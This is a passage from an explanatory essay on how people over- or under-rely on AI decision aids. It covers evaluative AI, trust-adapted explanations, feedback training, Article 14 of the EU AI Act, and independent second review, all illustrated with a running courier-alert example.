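People who knew the predictive values trusted the detector far more when it gave no alert, as they should have. They also seemed more cautious about alerts, but the three groups did not differ significantly in this caution or in how accurately they found threats. Knowing these values mainly helped them steer better. People who knew only the hit and correct-rejection rates had the lowest combined scores, which supports Du and colleagues' advice not to present those rates alone.

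If all silent trials look alike, a person should check either all of them or none, depending on how burdensome a check is and how harmful a miss would be. Du and colleagues instead treat the predictive value as the rate at which people should ideally follow the AI, so if silence is right 92% of the time, people should leave about 92% of silent trials unchecked. This isn't quite right, because someone who doesn't know which silent trials hide a threat gains little by checking 8% of them at random.

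The courier analyst loses most of the measured benefit because she never sees the travellers the system doesn't flag. A note that "about 1 in 112 of these alerts is true" would correct anyone who misread 0.87 as a probability, but it would be the same on every alert, so it couldn't help her choose between them. To do that, it would have to vary with the kind of alert, and even then people may not use it well. In a sonar experiment that Du and colleagues summarise, rings showing the likelihood of a target did not seem to help people distinguish targets from noise.

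### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes that AI should often stop recommending answers. In his *evaluative AI*, the system may rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which remaining options to explore and asks for evidence for and against each. The courier analyst could ask about the courier and garage hypotheses in turn.

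Two experiments in 2024 reached different conclusions about this approach. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested it by having people classify house prices as low, medium or high. It reports that the approach made people more accurate and reduced overreliance compared with a recommendation and explanation. Underreliance rose slightly, so people missed some good advice, but this loss was smaller than the gain from reduced overreliance.

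*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the study, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the person earned more, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

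| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The group using evaluative AI had the worst average accuracy, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that evaluative AI did harm. That group also took significantly longer than people given only a recommendation. Of the 91 people who could ask for evidence, 57 opened the evidence on both sides in every case.

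The "evidence" was a feature attribution divided into two lists, one for each answer. Participants could already see all 20 facts, so the lists added only how the model weighed them. Without a recommendation, participants also had to add up the weights themselves. The study is a fair test of what a designer could easily build today, but a weaker test of Miller's idea, which depends on evidence that helps people decide between explanations. Kornowicz also notes that Miller intended his approach for important decisions that people make rarely. A three-day investigation fits that description much better than the first look at an alert.

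### Explanations only when trust is too low or too high

Always showing an explanation may be the wrong policy if people need different help at different times. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, and then learned the correct answer.

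Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted their mistakes. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong only when trust was above 8. In one test, people answered science questions with help from the language model Llama 3.1. The results below come from moments when trust was low or high.

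| | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final answer correct | 58% | 68% |

This remedy is one of the few that reduced both kinds of error. It also worked better than always showing supporting explanations, which lowered the doctors' accuracy. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

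The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 members of the public in each. The explanations could also change people's trust, so the people who reached low-trust moments may have differed between groups. This makes the comparison at those moments less reliable than a comparison of the whole groups, where the improvements were smaller.

The larger obstacle is that the method needs a trust rating and the correct answer after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's past decisions instead of asking for ratings, but their best estimates correlated only about 0.5 with the actual ratings and often missed the moments that mattered.

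The method could do harm in the courier queue. In most of these experiments, the simulated AI was right about two-thirds of the time or more, so a person with very low trust was usually mistaken. But an analyst whose alerts are 99% false is right to have low trust in each one. If the method responded to her doubts with arguments for the alert, it would push her towards accepting false alarms. To avoid this, it would have to compare her trust with the alert system's actual precision, which the agency may not know.

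### Training with known outcomes

Training can change an analyst's judgement without adding anything to her screen. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, 117 people predicted incomes with an AI that was right 75% of the time. About half first had a feedback session that compared their confidence with their accuracy.

People who got the feedback rejected less of the AI's good advice but accepted about as much of its bad advice as the other group. They were also more accurate, averaging 78% even before they saw the AI's answers. The other group had only a few demonstration cases, so some of the improvement may have come from extra practice at predicting incomes.

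People trained to calibrate their own confidence more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They made fewer errors than the untrained group when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, and more when it did not. This training could therefore increase analysts' errors if their AI system gives every alert a score above 0.80.

In a separate experiment without an AI, Ma and colleagues also asked people to think of reasons why their answer might be wrong. This improved the match between confidence and accuracy about as much as feedback did, and it doesn't require known outcomes. But people found it more complex and mentally demanding, and it would be hard to keep up for thousands of alerts.

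### Thousands of alerts and unknown outcomes

A few seconds per alert add up across the whole courier queue. A 30-second wait before each of the 10,090 alerts would add 84 hours of work, and a ten-second wait would add 28. If evidence on request slowed the analyst as much as it slowed Kornowicz's participants, it would add about 30 hours. These delays would be trivial if they occurred only before she opened a three-day file.

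| Remedy | Wrong advice | Right advice | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing people to think first | Accepted less in one experiment, more in another | Probably rejected slightly more with forcing | Extra time on every case |
| Confidence scores | Resisted better when confidence is low | Accepted more when confidence is high | Scores checked against outcomes |
| Stating how likely alerts are to be true | No clear change | No clear change | Known precision |
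| Evidence for and against | Accepted less in one experiment | Rejected slightly more in the same one | Extra time and useful evidence |
| Explanations adapted to trust | Accepted less | Rejected less | Trust ratings and quick outcomes |
| Feedback training | No clear change | Rejected less | Solved cases |

Confidence scores and stated likelihoods suit a large queue best because they take seconds to read. But someone has to find out how often the alerts are true. Investigating 100 randomly chosen alerts would take the agency 300 working days, and it could expect to find about one courier. That would show that few alerts are true, but not whether an alert with a score of 0.95 is more likely to be true than one with 0.85.

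Feedback training is more practical, because the agency can run it on old cases before the analyst starts on the queue. It can also show her when she has dismissed a real courier, which she would otherwise almost never learn. But old cases include only the couriers somebody caught, so training on them could teach her to overlook couriers who behave differently. The old cases also don't show how common couriers are in the live queue, because the agency chooses how many to include.

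### What European law requires

Some governments have adopted rules on human review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it, and remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness is a modest safeguard, because the labels in Fysh and Bindemann's face-matching experiment swayed even people told to ignore them. The Act leaves developers and users to find something that works better.

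It has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the settings where a false match does the most harm.

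These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly beforehand, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for biometric identification and the other uses the Act lists as high-risk.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An intelligence agency in an EU country could therefore run the courier system without following Article 14. The Act would apply if the border police used the same system for ordinary law enforcement, but the two-person rule would still not cover the courier scores, because they are based on behaviour and do not identify anyone by face or body.

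### Why the second reviewer should not see the first verdict

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of true courier alerts and 30% of false ones, and a second reviewer with the same ability must confirm whatever the first accepts. If their errors are independent, a false alert passes both reviews 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the second reviewer instead sees the first verdict, copies it half the time and judges independently otherwise, a false alert passes both reviews 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 19.5% of the time.

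| Review of the courier queue | True alerts kept | False alerts kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 81 | 3,000 | 2.6% |
| Two, the second copying half the time | 77 | 1,950 | 3.8% |
| Two, independent | 73 | 900 | 7.5% |
| Two, the second always copying | 81 | 3,000 | 2.6% |

The independent reviewer removes 2,100 false alarms, twice as many as the one who copies half the time. She also misses eight more couriers than a single reviewer would, because requiring both to agree protects only against false alarms. A reviewer who always copies does not change the result.

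Hiding the verdict does not guarantee independence. Two people who compare the same pair of photographs may be misled by the same resemblance, and two analysts who read the same phone record may both find the call to the garage suspicious. If 30% of the false alerts looked convincing to every reviewer and the rest to none, a second review of the same material would remove no further false alarms. The second reviewer would help more by looking at something else, such as who owns the number.

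A reviewer can also infer a colleague's verdict if she receives only alerts that the colleague has accepted. The agency could prevent this by mixing in an equal number of dismissed alerts. That would double her work to about 6,200 alerts, but she would also see, on average, four of the nine couriers whom the colleague had dismissed.
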